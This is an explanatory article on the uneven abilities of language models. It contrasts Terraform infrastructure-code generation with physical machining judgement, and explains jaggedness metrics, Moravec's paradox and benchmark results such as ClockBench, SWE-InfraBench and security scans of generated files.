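# Uneven abilities of language models: infrastructure code compared with physical judgement

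## What it means for a model's abilities to be uneven

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do some kinds of work as well as a specialist but fail at other work that people find easier. Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. It matters to anyone who gives work to a model, because a model's success at one task is a less reliable guide to its success at the next than a person's would be. For example, models are supposedly better at writing code for computer infrastructure than at judging physical questions, such as whether a clamp can hold a part or a cutter can reach a corner.

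Suppose someone sends the same model two requests. The first includes a text file that defines a company's network at a cloud provider (a firm that rents out computers, such as Amazon Web Services) and asks the model to double the number of addresses in one part of the network. The second includes a picture of a brass part and asks for a plan to make it on a lathe and a milling machine. The part is 3/16 of an inch (4.8 mm) across and more than ten times as long as it is wide, with flats and small holes cut into it. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts, actually gave the second request to one new model after another, as he describes in *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (2025).

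Both answers are text, and both jobs are routine for someone in the trade. But the network is already described in text, in the file and the provider's reference manual, and a program can show within seconds whether the model's edit is valid and what it would do. The machining plan is about a piece of metal, a vice and a moving cutter. Karvonen argues that machinists write down little of what they use to judge such a plan because teaching it at the machine is quicker. Simulation software covers most of the cutting for this kind of part, though not for manufacturing in general, and mistakes on a real machine cost money.

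None of this proves that models are good at the first job and bad at the second. That is a matter for measurement.

### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. In basic training, it guesses the next word of a passage by assigning a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A training program then adjusts the network's internal weights so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, has about 175 billion weights, according to Melanie Mitchell's essay *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review. Further training, much of it on human ratings of the model's answers, produces a system that follows instructions and writes code. Many current models also accept pictures.

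An agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one to search a manual or run a test. The program executes it and returns the result as text, and the model writes the next command. Given the network request, a model on its own produces one edited file, but an agent can try the edit, get the error message and correct the mistake before anyone sees it.

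A benchmark is a collection of test items meant to measure one capability. GSM-8K, one of Mitchell's examples, consists of more than eight thousand school arithmetic problems in words. A common score is pass@1, the share of tasks a model solves on its first attempt. If pᵢ is the chance that the model solves task i on any one attempt, then over N tasks the expected score is

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

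This is an average over tasks and also an average over luck, which causes some trouble further on.

### A network written as a file

Infrastructure as code means files that define servers, networks and permissions, which a tool reads in order to create or change them. Terraform, made by the company HashiCorp, is one such tool. A Terraform file for the first request could be this short:

```
provider "aws" {
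  region = "us-east-1"
}

resource "aws_vpc" "main" {
  cidr_block = "10.0.0.0/16"
}

resource "aws_subnet" "app" {
  vpc_id     = aws_vpc.main.id
  cidr_block = "10.0.2.0/24"
}
```

The provider block selects the plug-in that Terraform uses to send requests to Amazon's cloud, and the region for the network. Each resource block describes one thing that should exist. It gives the thing's type, a local name, and then its arguments, which are the settings between the braces. The first resource is a private network with room for 65,536 addresses. The second is a subnet, a slice of that network with 256 addresses, and its first argument refers to the network it belongs to.

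HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* explains that Terraform configuration files are declarative. They describe an end state without giving an order of work, and Terraform derives the steps from the references between resources. It also keeps a state file that records what it has already built.

Changing one character, from /24 to /23, doubles the subnet to 512 addresses. An engineer then runs the plan command. Terraform compares the edited file with the existing infrastructure and lists the changes it would make, marking each as a creation, an update or a destruction, without changing the real network. The apply command makes the changes, normally after a person types an approval.

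Amazon does not allow anyone to resize an existing subnet, so the plan for this edit would show Terraform destroying and recreating the subnet, along with any servers that the file places inside it. HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* gives a harmless example. It passes a new secret value to a resource that generates random names. Terraform cannot update that resource in place, so the plan ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". The machine-readable copy of the plan lists the reason as "replace_because_cannot_update", so another program can detect the replacement too.

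The preview therefore shows the damage a change would do while the team can still cancel it, but someone has to read the preview and know that the subnet is in use. HashiCorp also notes that Terraform applies a saved plan without prompting for approval. This suits automated pipelines, but any review has to happen before the team runs the apply command.

### Knowing physics and judging a setup

Physical judgement means working out what will happen to real objects, or what can be done with them, in a particular situation. Knowing physics helps but is not the same thing, as the brass part shows.

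Textbooks give the bending of a rod gripped at one end as

δ = FL³ / (3EI)

Here F is a sideways push at the free end, L is the length that sticks out, E is the stiffness of the metal, and I equals πd⁴/64 for a round rod of diameter d. Suppose a brass rod 4.8 mm across sticks out by ten times its diameter, and E is about 100 gigapascals. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, moves the tip by about 0.14 mm, which is enough to ruin a precise part. If the rod sticks out by only three diameters, the same push moves the tip by 0.004 mm. This difference would help explain the machinists' rule of thumb that a part longer than three times its diameter needs special care.

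A model can state this law and calculate with it correctly but still produce a bad plan. The formula applies only once a machinist has decided how much of the part sticks out at each step, what supports the other end, which side the tool comes from, and where to clamp the part without covering the spot for the next hole. In Karvonen's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from early 2025, readily gave textbook cutting speeds but proposed clamping the part in ways that blocked the tool.

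The division between what models do well and what they do badly is not the same as the division between computer work and manual work. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, imagines a senior scientist advising a younger chemist over a video call. By a common definition, this is "cognitive" work because it can be done remotely, using only words and pictures. But Toner doubts that an AI system without the senior scientist's decades of tinkering would do it well.

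A task calls for physical judgement when the right answer depends on how solid things will bend, fit, slip or collide. Some tasks that involve hardware do not. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard into a game console. The difficulty was all in the software, and the model succeeded on the first try by reading the code of the two apps that control the keyboard.

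### From Moravec to the jagged frontier

Researchers noticed that machines' abilities were uneven long before language models existed. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox.

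Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes the early 1970s, when laboratories at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their reasoning programs. The programs reasoned about as well and as fast as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed altogether.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have sensed and moved for a very long time, and the brain does both so well that they feel effortless. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are not yet good at it, so on this view it isn't necessarily hard for a machine.

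In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the claim. A test would need a fair sample of all tasks, including those that are easy for both people and machines (tic-tac-toe) and those that are hard for both (predicting stock prices). AI researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so what is easy for people is bound to look hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also points out that vision was the standard example of a hard problem for machines until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012.

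*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes a milder claim, that how hard a task is for people correlates at best weakly with how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at picking out the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Narayanan's complaint about sampling applies here too, since any correlation depends on which tasks are included. Whatever the correlation, the two examples show that the harder of two tasks for people can be the easier one for a machine, though they give no reason to think the order will stay reversed.

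The word "jagged" came into use with language models. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues in September 2023, reported an experiment in which management consultants worked with and without GPT-4. The paper proposed that AI has a "jagged technological frontier", meaning that it does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as difficult. Ethan Mollick, one of the co-authors, described the frontier on his blog One Useful Thing as an invisible fortress wall that juts out in some places and folds back in others. GPT-4 could write a sonnet, for example, but a poem of exactly 50 words was outside the wall because the model handles text in chunks that do not line up with words.

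Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, credits the later phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, who used it in a social media post in July 2024. Karpathy's example was a model that could solve complex mathematics problems but gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. According to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Mollick replied within three minutes with a link to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it before.

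Moravec was writing about perception and movement, while the original "jagged frontier" study tested consultants only on office work. Applying the word "jagged" to machining therefore combines two ideas with separate histories.

The examples are also dated. By November 2026, Mollick judged that jaggedness in the newest models was no longer about simple errors. For example, when Fable 5.2 rebuilt a famously hard literature course, its first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect this fault on its own. Mollick called the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, but the definition used covers intellectual tasks done on a computer and explicitly excludes the physical world, so the verdict does not apply to the brass part.

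### Unevenness, low scores and inconsistency

A model's capability profile is its measured performance across different kinds of task. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines jaggedness as how far the pattern of strengths and weaknesses in that profile departs from the human pattern, and provides a numerical index of it. Under this definition, a model that falls equally far below people at every task has no jaggedness. Its average score would be low, but its failures would be unsurprising.

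Under the same definition, a gap between two raw scores is hard to interpret. Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of network edits and 30% of a set of machining plans. If practitioners show a similar drop, the machining set is harder, and the model is not uneven in this sense.

It also matters who the practitioners are. Most adults can neither edit a Terraform file nor plan a cut in brass, so a comparison with the general public would reveal little about either job. Cloud engineers are the natural comparison for the first and machinists for the second, and few people are both. Morris and colleagues allow for baselines of experts as well as average adults, and they pool many people because no single person is equally good at everything. Machinists find the brass part easy, but most adults would not.

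Inconsistency is different from unevenness. A chatbot normally draws its words at random according to the probabilities the network assigns, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. The pass@1 score does not distinguish the two. If one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time, both score 50%. If each model gets ten independent attempts at every task, the first still solves half of them, while the second solves about 99.9% (1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999).

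Those extra attempts help only if the user can recognise the good one. With a network edit, a program can discard the invalid files, and the plan shows many of the remaining errors. In Karvonen's trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the brass part's main features on roughly one attempt in four. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one that good about 94% of the time, but a person who could not identify the features unaided would have no way to tell which one.

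## How unevenness is measured

In March 2026 the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, answered 50.6% of the questions correctly, compared with about 90% for people, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. On some accounting tasks, a score of 50% would have been above the professionals' average. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the company Mercor gave simplified tasks from its accounting benchmark to 12 junior accountants, who averaged about 37%.

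Two tests of what sounds like the same skill can give very different scores. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 54.8% in a Chinese study of dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. On the leaderboard of ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, it scored 5%. Comparing the model's clock reading with, say, its accounting therefore requires a common scale, usually human performance.

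### Putting scores on a human scale

The simplest method is to divide the model's score by the human score. Stanford HAI does this in its chart of AI progress, where 105% means that the best model scored 5% higher than people. The size of the gap depends on whether one compares correct answers or errors. A model that reads 66.7% of clocks correctly, compared with 90.7% for people, has 74% of the human accuracy but makes 3.6 times as many errors. The ratio also ignores how much people differ from one another. Scoring ten points below average is unremarkable on a test where people's results vary widely, but very poor on one where almost everybody gets the same score. Stanford HAI also picks the best model for each test separately, so its chart does not show the profile of any single model.

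In January 2026 Morris and colleagues proposed measuring the distance in human standard deviations instead. (The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the average.) For each task i, the calculation starts with a z-score:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human average and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. A z-score of 1 puts the model one standard deviation above the average person, which is better than about 84% of people if their scores follow a bell curve.

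Morris and colleagues then clip the z-scores. In their example, any score above 3 becomes 3 and any below −3 becomes −3. This stops a single skill at which computers are extremely good from dominating the result, but they concede that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. It also hides any difference between a skill at which the model is slightly beyond the best people and one at which it is far beyond them.

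The jaggedness index J is then the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores over all N tasks, where z̄ is their average:

J = √( ((z₁ − z̄)² + (z₂ − z̄)² + … + (z_N − z̄)²) / N )

J runs from 0 to the clipping limit. The imaginary model scores 70% on network edits and 30% on machining plans. If cloud engineers average 80% on the edits and machinists average 40% on the plans, each with a standard deviation of 10 points, both z-scores are −1 and J is 0. If the machinists average 70% instead, the second z-score is −4, which is clipped to −3, so J is 1.

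### A worked example with two Gemini models

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition for strong school students, scored out of 15. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few coloured grids.

| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
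| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99. The average of its two z-scores is 0.49, and each is 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. With only two tasks, J is half the gap between the z-scores. For Gemini 3 Pro this gives (2.29 − 0.47) / 2 = 0.91. The newer model did better on both tests, and J fell because it improved more on the puzzles.

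Models have since overcome the weakness in this example. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the same series. Gemini 4 Carbon has tied the human score on a different kind of spatial task, drawing floor plans from photographs, in Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*.

### How easily the index moves

Two tasks are far too few for a profile, and Morris and colleagues offer theirs only as an illustration. But adding tasks can change J even when the model stays the same, because J depends on the mix of tasks. If someone added eight more mathematics tests on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did exactly as well as on AIME, the profile would have nine z-scores of 1.99 and one of −1.02, and J would drop from 1.50 to 0.90. That is as large as the drop between the two generations of Gemini. A fair mix would need some principle for choosing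 tasks. Morris and colleagues discuss lists of mental abilities, lists of practical skills and records of what people use models for, and there is no reason to expect the same J from all of them.

The choice of people to compare the model with matters just as much. The AIME average comes from students who are already good at mathematics, whereas the ARC average represents people in general. Most adults would score close to zero on AIME. Compared with them, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5.

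Human baselines are also often based on very few people. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning and trick questions, puts the human score at 83.7%, based on nine participants. The team once claimed on its page that this beat every model tested, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but has since crossed the claim out. With only nine people, a two-point lead was always weak evidence. Small samples are a bigger problem for z-scores, which also depend on the standard deviation. A standard deviation estimated from nine people is typically wrong by about a quarter, even if the scores follow a bell curve, and this makes the z-score wrong too.

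A model can also score as jagged on this index even if it gets full marks on every test. With perfect marks on both AIME and ARC-AGI-1, it would have z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57, and so a J of 0.47, because the average person is further from full marks on AIME than on ARC-AGI-1.

Finally, the formula compares an unaided model with unaided people, but in practice both use tools. The program around a model can greatly change its score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, on puzzle games. The model scored low with the official test program, but its scores tripled when OpenAI used a program that let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A profile based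 on the official program would have shown a severe weakness at these games, when much of the problem was that the model had lost its earlier reasoning.

The index can still be useful for comparing two models on a fixed set of tasks, with the same people and the same tools. But a single value of J is close to meaningless if it is quoted without those details.

### Six systems with similar profiles

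Researchers can also draw a profile without testing people. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, did this in August 2026 for three Google models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three small or older OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-nano and o4-mini).

Researchers collected 19,535 items from existing benchmarks. Two language models used written rubrics to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each item required each of 18 mental abilities. Their ratings disagreed on two abilities, so the researchers dropped those. The researchers merged the other 16 into eight because many of the demands were correlated. A statistical model used the record of which items a system passed to estimate the system's level on each of the eight.

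The estimate works through margins. The margin m for an ability is the system's level minus the level the item demands. The margins for all K abilities that an item needs then combine into one number:

M = −ln( (e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_K)) / K )

A system with a higher M is more likely to pass. This formula gives most of the weight to the weakest margin. Suppose an item demands level 2 in both language and object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. The six systems average 4.02 in language and 0.29 in object permanence, so the margins are 2.02 and −1.71. A plain average of the two margins is slightly above zero, but the formula gives −1.04.

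The systems had similar ability profiles. Memory for facts was the strongest ability, with an average level of 5.59, followed by social understanding and language. The weakest were planning of actions (1.99), working out how to use means to reach an end (1.22) and object permanence (0.29). The strongest and weakest abilities differed by more than five levels, whereas the best and worst systems differed by only about one level on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 in planning, well above the next system's 2.37, but reasoning about objects was still among its weakest abilities.

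The dip in object permanence across all six systems is weaker evidence than it seems that language models are particularly bad at physical matters. Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one rubric is as hard as level 4 on another. If the rubric for object permanence is harsh, every system will show a dip there, and the six profiles will resemble one another partly for that reason. The difference in the raw results is much less dramatic, with the systems passing 45.8% of the items that involved object permanence and 59.0% of those that involved memory for facts. Without human scores on the same items, nobody can tell how much of the dip is specific to the models. Differences between systems, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead in planning, are more reliable because the same rubric applies to all six.

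### What an anisotropy of 0.74 means

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 304 models on Chinese-language tasks and reported an "anisotropy" of 0.74. This number does not measure how uneven the models' abilities are, although "anisotropy" means unevenness.

The researchers sorted their tasks into 22 dimensions, such as branches of law, medicine and reasoning. For each pair of dimensions, they calculated the correlation across the models. The correlation is 1 if the models that do better on one dimension always do proportionally better on the other, and 0 if there is no such relation. The average over all 231 pairs was 0.26. The anisotropy is 1 minus that average.

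A correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. Imagine three models that score 60%, 70% and 80% on network edits but 10%, 20% and 30% on machining plans. The correlation is exactly 1 and the anisotropy is 0, although every model scores 50 points lower on machining. An anisotropy of 0.74 therefore means that the order of the models changes a good deal from one kind of task to another, but it does not measure how much any one model's scores differ between tasks.

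Some of the reordering may have little to do with ability. On tasks that required calling other software, models specialised as agents averaged 74.8 and general commercial models 62.4. Fang and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to developers having trained the specialised models on the exact format that the tests require.

The study includes a second measure for single models, which divides the spread of a model's 22 scores by their average (plus a small constant). The researchers first adjust each score for the difficulty of its dimension, which they judge by how well ten top models do. If all ten were bad at judging whether a clamp will hold, the adjustment would treat clamping as a hard subject and hide most of this weakness, which is the kind that matters for comparing infrastructure code with physical judgement.

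### One general ability

There is a reasonable case that focusing on unevenness misses the main fact, which is that some models are better than others at nearly everything. Psychologists have long known the same pattern in people, whose scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, and call the common factor *g*.

Fang and colleagues argue against a single general factor for models, but their results are compatible with one. With an average correlation of 0.26 across 22 dimensions, a single factor must account for at least 29% of the variation in the standardised scores, compared with under 5% if the dimensions were unrelated. The researchers also ranked 304 models under three different weightings of the tasks, and the average model moved by at most 11.4 places, less than 4% of the length of the list. Part of this stability arises because every weighting includes all the subjects.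 On two older Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE, the rankings moved only about half as much, and Fang and colleagues describe those tests as dominated by one general capability.

Progress over time supports the same view. In early 2025 the best models still scored below the average of Mercor's junior accountants, and by October 2026 several scored at or near 100% on the same tasks. Models also got much better at reading clocks over roughly the same period. On this view, a buyer should pick the strongest model and not worry about its particular strengths and weaknesses.

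But a strong general factor and a very uneven model are perfectly compatible. A simple version of the general-ability theory is

score of model m on task k = aₖ + bₖgₘ + error

where gₘ is the general ability of the model, bₖ is how much the task depends on it, and aₖ is a starting level that is the same for all models. Correlations and factor analysis measure whether scores vary together, so they begin by subtracting the average score on each task. This removes aₖ. In the example with three models, g explains all the differences between models, and the 50-point gap between network edits and machining plans sits entirely in aₖ, where factor analysis cannot find it.

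General ability (g) is useful for choosing a model, but it is a poor guide to which jobs to give it. Under the theory, if g keeps rising, scores on the weak tasks will rise too, provided those tasks depend on g at all.

### Olympiad gold and clock reading

Stanford HAI's best-known example of unevenness is that AI can win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 High was the best clock reader in March 2026, with the 50.6% mentioned above. Because these are different models, the example does not strictly show that any one model is uneven.

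In the same report, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about diagrams, charts and tables, but only 32.2% on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks. Its MMMU score was within half a percentage point of the best human expert's. Both tests use pictures and have a human baseline, so a general weakness with images or an unusually difficult test doesn't easily explain the gap. Claude Opus 4.6 led the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers, but scored 8.9% on ClockBench.

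ClockBench has 180 clock faces and 720 questions. The model has to read the time, add or subtract hours, turn a hand through a given angle, or convert to another time zone. When models misread a clock, their median error was between one and three hours, compared with three minutes for people. More reasoning did not clearly help. On an earlier leaderboard, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and the more expensive GPT-5 Pro scored 11.1%, while the "Instruct" version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and its "Thinking" version scored 14.4%. General ability alone would predict the opposite order in both pairs.

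The gap between the best model and people on ClockBench shrank from about 76 points to 24 in a year. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and the five human participants scored 89.1%. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored 66.7% and people scored 90.7%, according to leaderboard figures in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). These scores can't be converted into the z-scores that J requires, because the leaderboard gives an average for people but no standard deviation.

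Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because clock reading had become a benchmark, with one right answer for each picture and as many labelled examples as developers want to produce. This is a guess about what the companies did, but Stanford HAI describes a small-scale test of the approach, in which researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at reading familiar styles, but not at reading real photographs or clocks with distorted dials and thinner hands.

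## How well models write and change infrastructure code

How well language models write infrastructure code, supposedly the stronger of the two abilities, depends on what counts as a correct file. In two 2026 studies, Terraform accepted as valid about 85% of the files GPT-5.4 wrote without help. In one of the studies, only 62% of its files also met the full specification. Files from leading models almost never passed a strict security scan when the prompt did not mention security. On a late-2026 benchmark of faults in running systems, the best agent succeeded in 64% of its attempts.

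These results are compatible, because an infrastructure file can be right in several ways and each study checks different ones.

### Seven levels of correctness

In the first section's example, changing the subnet's range from 10.0.2.0/24 to 10.0.2.0/23 doubles its size, as the user asked. The surrounding network's range is 10.0.0.0/16. The first five rows of the table show wrong edits, and the last two show problems that remain after the correct edit.

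| Level | Error | What catches it | Why the level before misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file parses | A closing brace is missing | Any Terraform command that reads the file | – |
| Its arguments exist | The range appears under `cidr` instead of `cidr_block` | The validate command, which knows the allowed arguments | The braces and quotation marks are all in order |
| The plan succeeds | The range comes from a variable that has no value | The plan command | Validation does not need the values of variables |
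| It deploys | The range is 10.1.2.0/23, which lies outside the network | Amazon's servers, during the apply command | Terraform does not compare the two ranges when it plans |
| It does what the user asked | The range is 10.0.2.0/25, which halves the subnet | A test written for this request | A subnet of 128 addresses is perfectly legal |
| It is secure | Nothing logs the traffic in the network | A security scanner | The request did not mention logging |
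| It suits the running system | Terraform will destroy a subnet that has live servers in it | Someone who reads the plan and knows what is in use | The scanner looks for insecure settings, not for servers in use |

A file has to pass the first four levels in order, since Terraform cannot plan a file it cannot read. The other three levels are separate, so a file can do exactly what the user asked and still expose a database to the internet.

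Some levels also take more work to check than others. The validate command works on any Terraform file. Checking whether the code does what the user intended requires a new test for every request, and checking whether it fits a running system requires knowledge that may not be in any file.

### Low scores in 2024

The first large test suggested that models were weak at infrastructure code. *IaC-Eval* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2024) contains 458 scenarios for Amazon's cloud. Each has a description in ordinary English and a formal specification of what the infrastructure must contain, and a program checks the model's file against the specification. The best model, GPT-4, had a pass@1 of 19.36%, compared with 86.6% on EvalPlus, a popular test of Python programming.

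The 67-point gap does not show jaggedness without scores from cloud engineers for comparison, but it is evidence against the idea that infrastructure code is naturally easy for models. Kon and colleagues list the relative scarcity of public infrastructure code as one of the difficulties. Cloud providers publish long reference manuals, but complete working examples were harder to find.

By 2025 models had largely mastered the syntax of infrastructure code. *Multi-IaC-Eval* (Davidson, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested them on creating and changing files in three formats: Terraform, Amazon's CloudFormation, and the Cloud Development Kit (CDK), which lets developers define infrastructure in an ordinary programming language such as Python. The models could produce valid files more than 95% of the time, but they were worse at matching the request.

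The Multi-IaC-Bench dataset is probably easier than real work. Amazon's Nova Pro model wrote both the requests and the reference answers, and the researchers kept only answers that passed automatic checks, so requests that were too hard for Nova Pro would usually have been dropped.

### Edits to real projects

*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) starts from real code instead. The paper came out in June 2026 but tests models from early 2025 or before, so its scores are also out of date.

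The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, made 100 tasks from 34 CDK projects. For each task, they removed a block of working code and described what it should do. One description, for example, specifies permissions that let a program send WhatsApp messages, transcribe speech and call AI models in Oregon. Claude models drafted many of the tasks, and engineers reviewed them. Even with the models' help, an engineer could finish only about five good tasks a day.

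The model received the instruction and the whole project, which averaged ten files and 30,000 characters, and had one attempt to write the missing code. The CDK then converted the project into a CloudFormation template. Unit tests checked whether the template contained the right resources, settings and permissions, and an answer counted as correct only if it passed every test. The researchers did not deploy anything, so an answer that passed could still have failed on Amazon's servers.

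Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 20 models, at 34%. It passed 53% of the individual tests, so many of its wrong answers were partly right. Syntax errors made up 40% to 85% of failures, depending on the model, and were mostly settings that the CDK component did not accept. Tools report these errors at once. When models got error messages and documentation for a second attempt, the best score rose to 65%.

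Five of the models also made five separate attempts at every task:

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Average of five attempts | Solved at least once in five | Success rate on tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34% | 28.8% | 41% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26.4% | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 24% | 24.6% | 46% | 53% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 22.8% | 45% | 51% |
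| Llama 3.1 405B | 8% | 6.8% | 13% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. Claude succeeded in 144 of its 500 attempts, and all the successes were on 41 of the tasks. It made 205 attempts at those tasks, so its success rate on them was 70%.

Claude's 34% was somewhat lucky, since it averaged 28.8% over five attempts. But luck does not explain most of the failures. If Claude had a 28.8% chance of solving each task, it would have failed all five attempts on about 18 of the 100 tasks, but it did so on 59.

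Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve more of the tasks than Claude but was less dependable. A team with good tests could have run Gemini five times and kept the answer that passed, but Claude was better for a team that intended to use the first answer.

### Writing files in 2026

*Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) updated 186 tasks from IaC-Eval to current versions of Terraform and Amazon's plug-in, repaired some faulty tests, and recorded the first stage at which each answer failed. Without documentation or retries, GPT-5.4 wrote a valid file for 84.9% of the tasks. The plan also succeeded for 77.4%, and the file met the specification as well for 62.4%. The corresponding rates for the older GPT-4o were 59.1%, 51.1% and 41.4%.

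GPT-5.4's 62.4% probably understates its ability a little. Some specifications require a particular internal name that isn't in the request, such as "example" for a storage bucket. Jouini counts 11 such tasks, about 6% of the set. Another four tasks need a zip file that does not exist in the test environment. On the other hand, many tasks are small, and 45% involve only a single resource.

Permissions were the hardest subject. Even with documentation and several rounds of corrections, GPT-4o solved only 56% of the tasks about IAM, Amazon's system for deciding who may do what, compared with 95% of those about Amazon's relational databases. The model has to write the rules for a permission as a separate document in a different format and embed that document in the Terraform file.

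*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, May 2026) tested seven models on 17 of the original IaC-Eval scenarios and found that stronger and weaker models made different mistakes. CodeLlama 13B and Magicoder 7B, two small open models, often wrote text that Terraform could not parse. Gemini 2.5 Pro used settings from an older version of Amazon's plug-in. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (which the study calls Claude Opus 4) tended to attempt a more elaborate design but leave out a piece, such as the definition of a resource that the file referred to.

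Most valid files that failed at the planning stage did so only because they lacked a value that an engineer would have typed in. In 346 of 413 cases, the model had left a variable for the user to fill in, and the test did not supply a value.

There is much less evidence on deployment, which costs money and turns any security hole in the file into a real one. But some errors appear only on deployment. Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, give the example of a file that requests a service in Amazon's Japanese region, where it is not available. A validator may well accept the file.

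One system, IaCGen, does deploy its files and returns any deployment errors to the model for another attempt. *IaC-Guard-V* (2026) reports that IaCGen achieved success rates of 54.6% to 91.6% on 153 Amazon scenarios within ten rounds. Because these rates include later attempts, they are a poor guide to how often a model succeeds on its first. The deployed systems were also not necessarily safe. Vargas and colleagues report that only 8.4% of the project's files complied with its security rules after several rounds of feedback.

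### Valid files that are not secure

Vargas and colleagues mainly studied security, using scenarios that cover storage, encryption keys and private networks. They wrote six prompts for each scenario, varying whether the prompt included a worked example and how much security advice it gave (none, general guidelines, or a detailed list of the rules to satisfy). Seven models made five attempts at each prompt, for a total of 3,570 evaluations.

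Two scanners then checked the valid files. Checkov looks for breaches of good practice, such as missing encryption or logging, and a file passed only if it broke no rules. Trivy rates problems by severity, and a file passed if it had no problems rated medium or higher. The table gives the pass rates for the most detailed security prompt.

| Model | Valid files | Valid files that passed Trivy | Valid files that passed Checkov |
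|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 16.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.4% | 92.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 7.3% | 0% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 25.9% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Magicoder 7B | 21.2% | 0% | 0% |

When the prompt gave no security advice, none of the compared files from the three commercial models passed Checkov, and very few passed Trivy. With detailed advice, far more of Claude's and Gemini's files passed Trivy. GPT-5.4 did better with general guidelines than with the detailed list, apparently because the list led it to build more complicated key and log setups.

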